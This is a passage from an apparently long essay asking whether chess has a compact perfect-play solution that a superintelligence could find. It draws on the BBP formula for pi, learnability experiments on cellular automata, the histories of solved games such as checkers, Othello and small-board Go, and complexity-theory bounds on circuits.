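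A table can look random to every practical test and still be generated by a short, fast program. This only partly supports the optimists, because a compact solution could exist and still be infeasible to find. A superintelligence that had only the table would face the same obstacle as anyone else. Nobody designed chess to conceal its solution this way, or has shown that it does.

### The billionth digit of pi

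Gwern compared asking why an endgame move wins to asking why the billionth digit of pi, or of Chaitin's omega, is what it is. Pi is the fairer comparison, because short programs can produce both pi and the chess table. Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, is algorithmically random, as Bennett notes, which means that no program much shorter than its digits can print them.

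It might seem that reaching the billionth digit of pi requires computing all the earlier ones. In the 1990s David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula that makes this unnecessary for digits in base 16:

π = the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (1/16^k) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)]

Multiplying pi by 16^n moves its first n base-16 digits to the left of the point, where we can discard them. In the formula, this turns a term such as 1/(16^k × (8k + 1)) into 16^(n−k)/(8k + 1). Only its fractional part matters, so for k up to n we need only the remainder when 16^(n−k) is divided by 8k + 1. Repeated squaring gives this remainder in a few dozen multiplications, without writing out the full power. The terms beyond k = n shrink so fast that we need only a handful.

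For the billionth digit, we therefore add up about a billion terms and keep only a few small numbers in memory. This saves hardly any time over the fastest known methods for computing all of the first billion digits, which also take time only somewhat more than proportional to the number of digits. The formula does save nearly all of the memory, because those methods have to store numbers with billions of digits.

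A commenter brought up this formula for pi in response to Regan's wish for a small circuit that takes the number of a table entry and outputs only that entry. But minimax already saves memory in the same way for chess. If a chess formula's running time grew with the entry number, as it does for pi, it could need 10^44 steps for a single move.

A shortcut for chess would be a method whose running time depends on the length of a position's description. About 149 bits are enough to give every legal chess position its own number. The corresponding method for pi would find the billionth digit in roughly 30 steps, the number of binary digits in one billion, or some modest power of 30. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

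Pi therefore supports the sceptics on time, which matters more for perfect play. But it also shows that a limit of known methods can be mistaken for a limit of the problem. Earlier methods for finding a digit of pi required computing every digit before it, and a better formula removed that requirement.

### Good play may compress when perfect play does not

An intermediate view is that a small program can capture nearly all of good chess, while exact perfection consists largely of exceptions that no small program can capture. This view has no obvious advocate who has worked it out in full, but *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, comes closest. It describes intelligence as the ability to exploit structure and to find out, often only by trying, whether any structure is left. Its main evidence from chess is a neural network with 270 million parameters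 that plays fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead, yet remains weaker than the search program it learned from.

The essay infers that nobody has found a compact function that gives a position's value without search, but it accepts that one may exist and never be found. It overreaches in saying that nobody can prove there is no shortcut. For any fixed limit on program length and running time, there are finitely many programs, so in principle each could be tested against the table, though nobody could do this in practice. The network is also weak evidence about exact solutions, because it learned to imitate a program that makes mistakes.

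Manheim made a similar point about hard problems in general. He noted that finding the shortest tour through many cities is intractable in the worst case, yet real salesmen easily find routes that are efficient enough.

Finzi and colleagues offer a way to make this view precise by measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They look for the program that, within a fixed time limit, minimizes the sum of its own length and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", and the corrections measure what still looks random to that learner. In AlphaZero, one of their motivating examples, the rules and learning method have a short description, but the trained network takes up megabytes because training turned a great deal of computation into usable structure.

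Their experiments use rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers trained neural networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps, under three different rules:

- Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result almost perfectly.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress.
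- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they received more computing power.

The cellular automaton rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short, so we can't tell from a short rulebook whether its consequences can be compressed. Optimists expect chess to resemble rule 15, strict sceptics expect it to be closer to rule 30, and people in between expect it to resemble rule 54.

A further experiment with rule 54 compared networks that directly predicted the state after 64 steps with networks that also wrote out intermediate states. With little computing power, the direct networks did better. The researchers think these networks learned approximate patterns, such as shapes that travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter total description, probably because they had learned to calculate the result exactly by applying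 the rule over and over, which made the approximations unnecessary.

In chess, exact calculation from the rules is far beyond any foreseeable computer, so a player has to rely on learned patterns and some search. This is consistent with the intermediate view that near-perfect play compresses while the exact solution does not, but it doesn't establish that view. Finzi and colleagues don't claim this either. They trained networks on chess, but used records of games that people played on the website Lichess, which are evidence about how people play.

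A program that is right about almost every chess position could still make too many errors to list. If a program of manageable size gave the right value for all but one in a trillion positions, it would still misjudge about 4.8 × 10^32 of them. To leave only a trillion exceptions to list, it could misjudge only about one position in 5 × 10^32. Looking a few moves ahead would correct some of the errors, and the rest might follow a rule of their own, which would make a compact solution possible. A weak solution would need to correct only the errors that could arise while following its own strategy. These might be a tiny fraction of the total, but nobody knows how many there would be.

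## How games have been solved, and how forecasts of it fared

Since the 1980s, people have used computers to solve several games much harder than tic-tac-toe. For most of these games, we know roughly how many positions exist and how many the solvers stored or searched. Comparing the two numbers gives some sense of how much enumeration a good idea can save.

### Rules and threats

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each six squares high, and the first to line up four discs wins. James Allen and Victor Allis solved it independently in October 1988, both finding that the first player wins by starting in the middle column. Allis's program used strategic rules that can settle some positions without looking ahead.

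The simplest of these rules is called claimeven. If the rows are numbered from the bottom, a second player who always replies in the column the first player just used gets every square in rows two, four and six. Every vertical or diagonal line of four passes through two of these rows, so the first player can complete only horizontal lines in rows one, three and five. Claimeven therefore blocks 57 of the board's 69 possible lines of four.

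The other 12 lie in rows one, three and five. A second player who used claimeven in every column would lose, because the first player could take four neighbouring squares in the bottom row. Allis's program therefore combined claimeven with rules that block other lines. Under one of these rules, when two squares are both playable and the opponent takes one, the player takes the other, which blocks every line that needs both. Some rules clash because they call for different replies to the same move. If the program found a set of rules that didn't clash and together blocked every line the opponent could still complete, this proved that the opponent couldn't win from that position, so the program stopped searching there.

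Counting rows can also prove a win. Suppose the first player needs only the third square of an empty column to complete a line, and all the other columns are full. Those columns hold 36 discs, an even number, so it is the first player's turn. The first player takes the bottom square, the second player has to take the one above it, and the first player wins with the third.

These rules shortened the search but didn't remove it, and faster computers have since made them less necessary. Böck, who has now stored a value for every position, reports that a program can solve any position more than eight moves into the game within seconds.

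Gomoku is a much larger game. Two players place stones on a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. Each point can be black, white or empty, which gives 3^225 (about 10^107) arrangements, far more than there are chess positions. Allis and his colleagues nevertheless showed in 1993 that the first player can force a win. A player with four in a row threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent has to block. An attacker can string many such threats together, and each leaves the opponent only one or a few replies. A program can therefore look very far ahead without following many branches. Considine groups Connect Four and gomoku with Qubic, which is tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, as early solutions in which knowledge of the game removed much of the search.

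Gomoku has vastly more positions than chess, yet a 1990s computer could solve it. But the method, which looks for a winning chain of threats, works only if one side has a forced win. To prove that a game is a draw, a solver has to show that each side has a defence against everything the other might try. Most experts expect chess to be a draw, so the method used for Gomoku probably won't solve it.

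### Storing every position

No one has found such a shortcut for Nine Men's Morris. Each player places nine pieces on a board of 24 points and then slides them along lines, removing an enemy piece for every row of three. Ralph Gasser solved the game in 1993 with a database of about 10^10 positions, which covered all play after the pieces are placed. A search 18 moves deep connected the empty board to the database and showed that the game is a draw. Considine calls it the earliest non-trivial game generally considered to have been solved without much help from knowledge. He also lists it as strongly solved, although Gasser covered the opening phase with the search rather than the database.

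John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, in 2002. They ran retrograde analysis on many processors at once, obtained values for all 9 × 10^11 positions, and found that the game is a draw with perfect play. In 2014 Geoffrey Irving did the same for Pentago, in which players place marbles and then twist a quarter of the board. Pentago has 3 × 10^15 positions, and the first player wins.

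Programmers solved awari and Pentago by enumerating and solving every position in each game. They needed a lot of ingenuity to organise the work and fit it into memory.

A recent solution illustrates this kind of ingenuity, although it concerns a one-player game with chance, which Zermelo's theorem doesn't cover. In the video game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles together to merge equal ones. Kaneko and Yamashita (2025), in *Strongly Solving 2048_{4×3}*, solved a version with 12 squares instead of 16. They noticed that sliding and merging never changes the sum of the tiles, and that the new tile after each move raises the sum by two or four. A program can therefore process the states in order of their sums and keep only the states for a few sums in memory. No sum has more than about 300 million states, so a personal computer finished the job in a few days, though it still had to visit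 all 1.15 × 10^12 states.

### Checkers from both ends

Checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to store. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a weak solution, which proved that perfect play leads to a draw. They used retrograde analysis to build a database of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 3.9 × 10^13 in all, and then searched forward from the starting position until they reached positions in the database.

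This works because captures in checkers are permanent. The game starts with 24 pieces, and a forward search can stop once 14 have been captured, without reaching the end of the game. The search needs only one good move for the side whose result it is proving, though it must cover every reply by the other side. It estimated how much work it would take to prove or disprove each unsettled position, and started with the positions that seemed to need the least work.

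*Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing programs, attributes much of the strength of Schaeffer's earlier champion program, Chinook, to the same kind of table, a database of positions with eight pieces. Fanorona, a board game from Madagascar, was solved in 2008 with the same combination of a database and a forward search.

Considine points out that the larger solutions follow the same plan. The solvers pick a set of intermediate positions that would cut off most of the search from the starting position, solve that set by brute force, and then connect the starting position to it. Knowledge of the game helps them choose the set.

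### Othello: two numbers that are easy to confuse

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported a weak solution of Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Each move fills one of the board's 64 squares, and four are filled at the start, so a game can't last more than 60 moves. Takizawa used this limit in place of an endgame database.

The work went in three stages:

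1. Takizawa listed the positions with 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves. There were 2,958,551 of them, counting mirror images and rotations once. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the value of each.
2. From these he picked 2,587 positions and guessed a result for each. He chose them so that if every guess was right, the starting position had to be a draw.
3. To test the guesses, another program picked positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax solved each of these by searching to the end of the game. Where a result differed from the estimate, the program took the true value into account and picked more positions, until the proof was complete.

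In the third stage, Edax solved 1,505,367,525 positions, which is the figure of 1.5 × 10^9 that appears in lists of solved games. To do this, it searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, roughly a billion for each one solved. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would need about 1,300 years. Edax still searched only about one position for every 6.6 billion in the game.

Edax's estimates only affected the order of the work. A wrong estimate wasted time but couldn't make the result wrong, because the values came from complete searches. Takizawa couldn't skip positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. These took up a large part of the computing, and some took surprisingly long. He suspects that Edax misjudges positions that rarely come up in real games, which a proof still has to cover.

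Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. His program looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty and then uses Edax, which can need a lot of computing in some positions. The program never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake. He proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always gives the best move, even after the opponent makes a mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) reports such a solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board, computed on one workstation.

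The table puts the main solutions side by side. The figures for Nine Men's Morris, awari, checkers and Pentago are Considine's.

| Game | Year | State space | Positions stored or searched | Grade | What did most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | 1988 | 4.5 × 10^12 | no comparable count | weak | strategic rules and search |
| Gomoku (15 × 15) | 1993 | at most 10^107 | no comparable count | weak | search through threats |
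| Nine Men's Morris | 1993 | 10^10 | 10^10 stored | strong, except in the opening | storage |
| Awari | 2002 | 9 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^11 solved | strong | storage |
| Checkers | 2007 | 5 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^13 stored, plus a forward search | weak | storage and search |
| Pentago | 2014 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 solved | strong | exhaustive backward analysis |
| Othello | 2023 | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^9 selected, 1.5 × 10^18 searched | weak | search |

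### Go on small boards

Researchers have solved Go only on small boards. They solved the 4 × 4 board in 2000 and the 5 × 5 board in 2003, and by 2009 a program called MIGOS had solved most rectangular boards with up to 30 points. However, MIGOS used a simplified repetition rule. The Chinese rules as written include positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

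The superko rule makes Go much harder to solve. A solver normally stores the value of each position and reuses it when another order of moves leads to the same position. Under superko, the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game, so the stored value may be wrong the second time. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) presents a method that avoids most of this problem. Suppose a program has proved that Black wins from some position, and it reaches the same position by another route. The new history may forbid some moves that were legal before. If it forbids only White's moves, the proof still holds, because White has fewer options. Roughly, the program has to check only whether the new history contains an arrangement that Black needs to create, along with a few safeguards.

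On the 3 × 7 board, this theorem cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million, a factor of almost 6,000. The program took 16 minutes on six threads to prove that Black wins every point of the 5 × 5 board, while the previous best program had taken over five hours on slower hardware. The new program also found the first superko values for 23 other boards. On the 5 × 6 board, Black wins by four points, and the proof took about 1.6 × 10^12 steps.

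The theorem reduced the work needed to solve every board, but it barely slowed the growth from one board to the next. Kharma and Schintke find that the effort rises about tenfold for every two or three extra points, a factor of between 2.2 and 3.2 per point. The number of Go positions grows by a factor of almost three per point. The theorem therefore saved a factor of thousands, but the remaining work still grew about as fast as the number of positions, or only somewhat more slowly. They estimate that the 6 × 6 board, which has 36 points compared with 361 on an ordinary board, would take at least 10^14 steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines, and they consider it out of reach without a qualitative advance.

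Two of their results also count against a simple formula. On the 4 × 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the MIGOS rules but only 12 under superko, because of a rule that matters at the very end of the game. On boards with a single row, Black's margins for lengths 9 to 15 are 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 2. These fit a pattern that repeats every four lengths, which would make the next margin 2, but the margin for length 16 is 1. Lengths 17 and 18 fit the pattern again, so a longer cycle or a more complicated rule may still exist.

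### A rule extracted from a table

A rule did replace enumeration for one recent game. Two players take turns claiming cells of a square grid, and the first to hold the four corners of an upright square of any size wins. Reid proved in *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) that the first player wins on every board from 5 × 5 upwards. A single rule wins on every board from 6 × 6 upwards.

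Under the rule, the first player tries to build a plus, which is a stone with four others at the same distance above, below, left and right. Suppose the first player holds the centre and the lower arm. Adding the left arm gives three corners of a square, so the opponent has to take the fourth. Adding the upper arm threatens another square, which the opponent also has to block. Adding the right arm threatens two squares at once, and the opponent can block only one. If stones are in the way, the first player first makes a few other threats to prepare a plus elsewhere.

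After the opponent's second move, every move the rule prescribes is a threat, so checking the rule means trying all possibilities only for the opponent's first two moves. A 23 × 23 board has 277,728 such pairs of moves, and 79 sequences are enough to answer them all. A player who follows the rule always wins by the 17th move, counting both players' moves. Reid proved that any game on a larger board mirrors one on the 23 × 23 board, since distant stones can hardly interfere. Reid checked the proof in Lean, though the check relies, as usual, on trusting the software that ran the large calculations.

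Reid extracted this rule from an earlier strategy stored as a lookup table, in which nearly all the winning sequences turned out to be parts of a plus. John Nunn also derived rules from chess tablebases, but only for small groups of positions. Only the smallest winning board, 5 × 5, still needs a table. It has less room for threats, and for 104 pairs of replies Reid's solver found no short win that used threats alone. It is not known whether a short rule exists for that board.

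*The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (Guan, 2026) gives another explicit rule that works on every board above a certain size. The winner is the first to claim n cells of an n × n board with no two in the same row or column. Žarko Ranđelović had already proved that the first player wins whenever n is at least 4, and Guan's strategy wins by that player's (n + 2)th move. The proof covers every size at once, whereas an exhaustive check of the 6 × 6 board alone had to follow 75.8 million lines of play.

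In both games, the first player starts making threats before the opponent can make any, and every move after that is a threat. The opponent has to keep blocking, so the other possible replies don't matter. Gomoku was solved for the same reason, but chess and Go seem to lack this feature. The precedent is still encouraging for the optimists, because in Reid's case nobody could have told from the table's size that a paragraph would replace it.

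### Has an AI system supplied the idea?

No AI system found the key idea in any of the solutions described here. If one had, the question about superintelligence would look different. Sirgedas, who answered a question about the square game on the mathematics site MathOverflow, proposed the plus in 2010, and Reid worked out how to use it. An AI system called Aristotle helped Guan translate the finished proof into Lean, which is all Guan credits it with. Kharma and Schintke's Go program contains a learned component, a simple statistical model with 14 inputs that estimates who is winning. It cuts the search by a factor of about three compared with a hand-made estimate, but it only determines what the program examines first, as Edax's estimates did for Othello.

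The closest thing to an exception is Liang's *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (2026). Liang's algorithm works on games in which players remove tokens from heaps and sometimes split them. It first constructs a candidate finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a position symbol by symbol and outputs which player wins. It then tries to prove the automaton correct for every position, with any number of heaps. When the proof succeeds, a program has found a compact solution that no person wrote down. But the program is a conventional algorithm, and Liang supplied the idea of looking for such machines.

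Other recent solutions of new games needed no special idea. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (Young, 2026) covers a 2025 card game in which two pawns move over a shrinking 4 × 4 grid. Ordinary alpha-beta search finds a perfect move in milliseconds, so there is no point in storing a table. *The 3 × 3 Solution to the Game of Tak* (Marrow, 2025) completes a solution that Joshua Achiam had begun for the smallest board of Tak, a game that first appeared in a novel. The first player wins whatever the opening placement.

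### What ingenuity has saved

In the best-known games solved since gomoku, ingenuity reduced the enumeration without replacing it. The share of positions that solvers had to process fell from all of them in awari to about one in 13 million stored for checkers and one in 6.6 billion searched for Othello. Part of this fall comes from accepting less complete solutions, since the checkers and Othello solutions are weak and the awari solution is strong. The total work kept rising, from 10^10 positions for Nine Men's Morris to 1.5 × 10^18 for Othello.

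The kind of insight behind the solutions also changed. Allis's rules for Connect Four were facts about the game that a person can learn and use. The checkers and Othello proofs relied on ideas about how to search, which give a player almost no help in choosing a move.

This list is a poor guide to how rare compact solutions are, though, because it consists of games that took heavy computing to solve. Considine observes that people stop caring about games that are very small or have a very powerful trick. Nim, for example, has an easy rule for perfect play, so people treat it as mathematics and don't count it among the great solved games.

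The same selection works in the other direction for chess and Go, which have stayed interesting for centuries partly because nobody has found a trick that spoils them. This makes an easy trick unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a trick that is too hard for people to find.

### How the forecasts fared

Researchers and players have often predicted which games would be solved, how much work it would take and what the result of perfect play would be. Some of these forecasts can now be checked.

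| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allis, 1994 | the number of positions a solution of Othello would require | too high: Takizawa says he needed far fewer |
| Othello experts, before 2023 | perfect play in Othello is a draw | right |
| Common view of Connect Four, before 2025 | a complete lookup table is infeasible | wrong: Böck produced one on consumer hardware |
| Sirgedas, 2010 | the first player can win the square game by building a plus | right from 6 × 6 upwards, by Reid's proof |
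| Sirgedas, 2010 | the square game is a draw on the 5 × 5 board | wrong: the first player wins |
| Schaeffer, quoted in 2015 | nobody will solve chess in his lifetime | open |
| Takizawa, 2023 | chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved | open |
| Kharma and Schintke, 2026 | 6 × 6 Go needs at least 10^14 steps | open |

The two forecasts of the effort needed to solve a game that can now be checked were both too pessimistic. Takizawa attributes the difference for Othello to how he set up the search. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, especially since people are more likely to revisit a forecast after someone has solved the game with less effort than predicted.

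Schaeffer's forecast deserves some weight because he spent years on the checkers proof. HotAir's *Will computers solve chess?* quotes him saying that chess "will need a real change in technology". It also quotes David Levy, then president of the International Computer Games Association, who says that chess has too many possible games and six kinds of piece where checkers has two. Levy's first reason is weak, since a game of taking stones from a pile of 10^170 allows far more possible games than chess, yet anyone can play it perfectly. His second is better, because more kinds of piece make simple rules for perfect play less likely.

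As of October 2026, no forecasting site appears to have an open question on when chess will be solved, so there is no crowd estimate to compare with Schaeffer's.

According to an article excerpted by HotAir, the hardest solved game became 100 million times more complex in two decades, which matches the step from Connect Four to checkers. Othello, solved 16 years after checkers, was 20 million times more complex again. Chess has about 5 × 10^16 times as many positions as Othello, which is roughly two more steps of 100 million. At that pace, someone would solve chess in the 2060s.

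There is good reason to doubt this extrapolation. It assumes that solvers will keep needing a smaller and smaller share of the positions, but each earlier step relied on a convenient feature of the game. Othello ends within 60 moves, so a computer can search its last 36 moves completely. In checkers, players capture pieces until the position is in a database, and Schaeffer's database covered positions with up to 10 of the 24 starting pieces. In chess, pieces can move back and forth for a very long time, and the complete tablebases cover positions with up to 7 of the 32 starting pieces. Takizawa himself thinks that chess may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

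## What the hardness theorems say about a board of fixed size

Complexity theorists have proved that when the board can grow without limit, chess, Go and checkers are hard to solve by any method, including those nobody has thought of yet. These proofs don't rule out a shortcut that a superintelligence could use on the standard 8×8 chessboard.

### Letting the board grow

Generalised chess uses an n × n board, with one king for each side and any number of other pieces. The input is an arbitrary position, not just the starting one, and the task is to decide whether White can force a win. Theorists ask how the time or memory needed grows with the length of the input, and sort problems into classes by the answer:

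- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length.
- PSPACE contains those that need only polynomial memory, however long the program runs.
- EXPTIME contains those that a program can solve in exponential time.
- EXPSPACE contains those that need at most exponential memory.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time program can translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

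How long a game can last largely determines its complexity class. In Hex and Othello every move fills a cell, so the game ends within n² moves, and a minimax program that follows one line of play at a time needs little memory. Both games are PSPACE-complete. Chess without a move limit can go on for exponentially many moves. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this version is EXPTIME-complete in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981). J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and then for checkers. His Go result uses the Japanese ko rule, which forbids immediately recreating the previous position but allows longer cycles.

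The result for chess changes with the rules. Regan notes that a generalised fifty-move rule, which limits the length of games, makes chess PSPACE-complete. Banning repeated positions makes the game harder, and Robson showed in 1984 that chess and checkers are EXPSPACE-complete under such a ban. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, proved the same for Go with a no-repetition rule, provided the input includes a compressed record of the game so far.

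| Game on a growing board | Rule that matters | Complete for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hex, Othello | every move fills a cell | PSPACE |
| Chess | generalised fifty-move rule | PSPACE |
| Chess, checkers | no limit on the length of play | EXPTIME |
| Go | Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME |
| Chess, checkers | no position may recur | EXPSPACE |
| Go | no position may recur, compressed history supplied | EXPSPACE |

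Ordinary chess is the 8 × 8 member of more than one of these families, so it has no complexity class of its own.

### How a board game can encode logic

In Kalah, a game in the same family as awari, players scoop up the stones in a pit, drop them one by one into the following pits and try to collect the most. *Sowing the Seeds of Intractability* (Dickey and Mader, 2026) proves that Kalah is PSPACE-complete when the number of pits can grow and the input lists every stone separately.

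The proof turns logical formulas into Kalah positions. Each formula asks whether there is a value of x such that for every value of y there is a value of z, and so on, that makes a statement true. This can be treated as a game in which one player picks values to make the statement true and the other picks values to make it false. In the Kalah version, two of Bob's piles threaten a group of Alice's pits, and she has time to capture only one of them. Capturing one pile stands for "true" and capturing the other stands for "false". One of the choices also adds a stone to certain other piles, which record the value. At the end, Bob picks one clause of the formula. Alice can make the capture she needs only if one of the recording piles has exactly the right number of stones, which happens only if her values satisfy that clause. So Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. Most of the proof deals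 with players who make other moves.

These positions are very different from the start of a game, where every pit holds the same number of stones. Dickey and Mader point out that their theorem doesn't settle how hard those uniform openings are. They also show that a polynomial-time method exists for any fixed number of pits, however many stones there are. Programmers had already solved Kalah with six pits a side and up to six stones in each.

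### Why only some of the bounds are unconditional

The lower bound for an EXPTIME-complete game rests on the time hierarchy theorem, which proves that some problems need exponential time. One is to decide whether a program of length m, given its own text as input, answers "yes" within 2^m steps. Suppose a program F could always decide this in polynomial time. We could then write a program D that runs F on its input and gives the opposite answer. If we pad D with enough unused text, it finishes within its 2^m steps when given its own text. F's answer must then match D's, but D gives the opposite of F's answer, so F cannot exist.

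Some problems in EXPTIME have been proved to have no polynomial-time solution. Generalised chess without a move limit is EXPTIME-complete, so a polynomial-time program can turn each case of such a problem into a chess position. Generalised chess therefore has no polynomial-time solution either, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, call this one of the few kinds of true lower bound in complexity theory.

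The corresponding argument fails for Hex, Othello and Kalah, because nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE takes more than polynomial time. These games have no fast general method unless P equals PSPACE, which almost all theorists think is false. The same is true of chess with a move limit, the version closest to the game people play.

### If someone handed over the solution

The time bounds apply to a single program that has to handle every board size. A compact solution for one size could take a million years to prepare, as long as the result is short and fast. Theorists study such solutions using Boolean circuits.

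A circuit takes a position as a string of bits and passes the bits through gates, each computing AND, OR or NOT, until a final gate outputs the answer. Its size is the number of gates, and since it has no loops, a small circuit is also fast. Each board size can have its own circuit, and it doesn't matter how anyone found it. P/poly is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

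The textbook *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) explains how generous this definition is. Every yes-or-no function has a circuit of exponential size that stores the table of answers. P/poly even includes some problems that no program can solve, because if a problem has only one question for each input length, the circuit for that length can store the one-bit answer.

Even so, small circuits for generalised chess probably don't exist. Building on work by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, Albert Meyer proved that if every problem in EXPTIME had polynomial-size circuits, EXPTIME would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level, NP, contains questions of the form "is there a short x that passes a quick check?" The second level contains questions of the form "is there a short x such that, for every short y, the pair passes a quick check?" Each further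 level adds another alternation between "is there" and "for every".

Chess without a move limit illustrates the idea of the proof. Because this game is EXPTIME-complete, small circuits for it would give small circuits for every EXPTIME problem, including finding how many moves a win takes. We could therefore decide whether White wins a position by asking whether there is a small circuit that labels it a win and whose labels are consistent at every position on that board. For example, a position labelled a win in k moves must have a move to a position labelled a loss in fewer moves. If all the labels are consistent, they are all correct. This is the minimax test that GistNoesis proposed for a neural network, with move counts added so that positions can't be labelled wins when play only repeats. The question now has the form "is there a circuit such that, for every position, the labels are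 consistent?", which puts it in the second level.

If small solutions existed for every board size, the question of who wins a game lasting exponentially many moves would reduce to a statement with one "there is" followed by one "for every". Most theorists find this hard to believe. Their doubt is about whether small solutions exist, not whether anyone could find them. If a superintelligence gave us a solution for each board size, we should expect some to be wrong or enormous. The same argument works for chess with a move limit, with PSPACE in place of EXPTIME.

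None of this is a proof, and the survey *Algorithms for Circuits and Circuits for Algorithms* describes whether EXPTIME problems have polynomial-size circuits as a question that theorists still study. Arora and Barak use Meyer's theorem to show that if P equals NP, then some EXPTIME problems lack small circuits. Anyone who proved that generalised chess has small circuits would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is itself an open question.

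A circuit that gives exact values can serve as a strategy, like Shannon's exact scoring function. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, studied strategies more directly. They considered machines that must respond correctly to every sequence of inputs from their surroundings, much as a player must respond to an opponent, and asked whether a short specification always has a small machine that satisfies it. For specifications in a standard logic called CTL, they proved two equivalences:

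- A small machine always exists, if any machine does, exactly when PSPACE equals EXPTIME.
- A machine that is both small and fast always exists, if any machine does, exactly when EXPTIME problems have polynomial-size circuits.

Length and time per move thus separate here as they do in chess.

Fearnley and colleagues conclude that some short specifications probably have no small machine, since few people expect either condition to hold. But proving that a particular family of specifications needs large machines would require solving a notoriously difficult open problem, and they take this as a sign that the specifications people meet in practice may well have small machines. That inference is weak, because a statement can be true and still be very hard to prove. The difficulty of proving that P and NP differ has convinced hardly anyone that they are equal, and difficulty in proving that chess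 has no compact solution is equally poor evidence that it has one.

### Most functions need huge circuits

In 1949 Shannon showed that most functions need large circuits, because there are too few small circuits to compute them all. In Arora and Barak's version, there are at most s^(3s) circuits with s gates, but 2^(2^b) yes-or-no functions of b bits. When b is at least 100, almost all of these functions need at least 2^b/(10b) gates.

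A typical function of the 149 bits that identify a chess position needs a circuit of about 5 × 10^41 gates, too many for a compact solution. But "White can force a win" isn't typical, because it follows from short rules, and Shannon's count gives no information about any particular function. Arora and Barak make this point about explicit functions in general. When they wrote, the best lower bound proved for a problem in NP was five gates per input bit, or fewer than 750 gates for 149 bits.

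Short rules don't guarantee a small circuit. The phrase "the alphabetically first function among those that need the largest circuits" completely defines a function that has no small circuit. Meyer showed around 1973 that a program can compute this function in exponential memory, as Stockmeyer and Meyer recount in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. Optimists who rely on the short rulebook of chess need a further reason to think that chess is unlike this function.

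Meyer's example also shows, without any unproved assumption, that one version of chess has no polynomial-size circuits for all board sizes. When no position may recur, generalised chess is EXPSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time program can translate Meyer's function into it. Polynomial-size circuits for this game would therefore give polynomial-size circuits for Meyer's function, which has none. The argument doesn't extend to ordinary repetition rules, because nobody has shown that some function computable in exponential time needs circuits larger than polynomial size.

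### One board of 64 squares

Even an unconditional theorem about growing boards sets no limit on the 8 × 8 board, because the answer to any question about that board can be looked up in one fixed table in constant time. *10 quick takes about AGI* and Gwern's essay raise this objection in general terms, and Regan makes the same distinction when he describes ordinary chess as a matter of "concrete complexity".

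Stockmeyer and Meyer explain that an exponential lower bound can be too weak to rule out fast solutions for short inputs. Such a bound often takes the form c^m, where m is the length of the input and c is a constant above 1. If c is only slightly above 1, the bound stays small until the input is very long. With c = 1.01 and one symbol per square, the bound for an 8 × 8 board is about two steps. It doesn't reach a billion steps until the board is 46 squares wide.

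Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that a hardness theorem can apply to a fixed size. They considered a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, and proved that any circuit that decides which statements of up to 610 symbols are true needs more than 10^125 gates. Such a circuit would not fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. Letting the circuit use random bits and err up to a third of the time barely helps, because the same bound then holds at 614 symbols. They proved these bounds by writing a statement about a function that needs the largest possible circuits and making it as short as they could.

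Complexity theory can deal with a single finite problem, but the objection still holds for chess because nobody has encoded a similarly difficult function in positions on 64 squares, as this method requires. There may not be enough room to do so, since Stockmeyer and Meyer's statements take up 3,660 bits and chess positions need only 149.

### Would a trick that works only at size eight be a coincidence?

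Sceptics can reply that a method for 8 × 8 chess would presumably exploit how pieces move and block one another, which is the same on every board. If the method failed on larger boards, that would need an explanation. Fraenkel (2006) makes a similar argument. He grants that size alone doesn't make a game hard, but considers an undiscovered easy strategy for chess "rather unlikely", partly because n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete.

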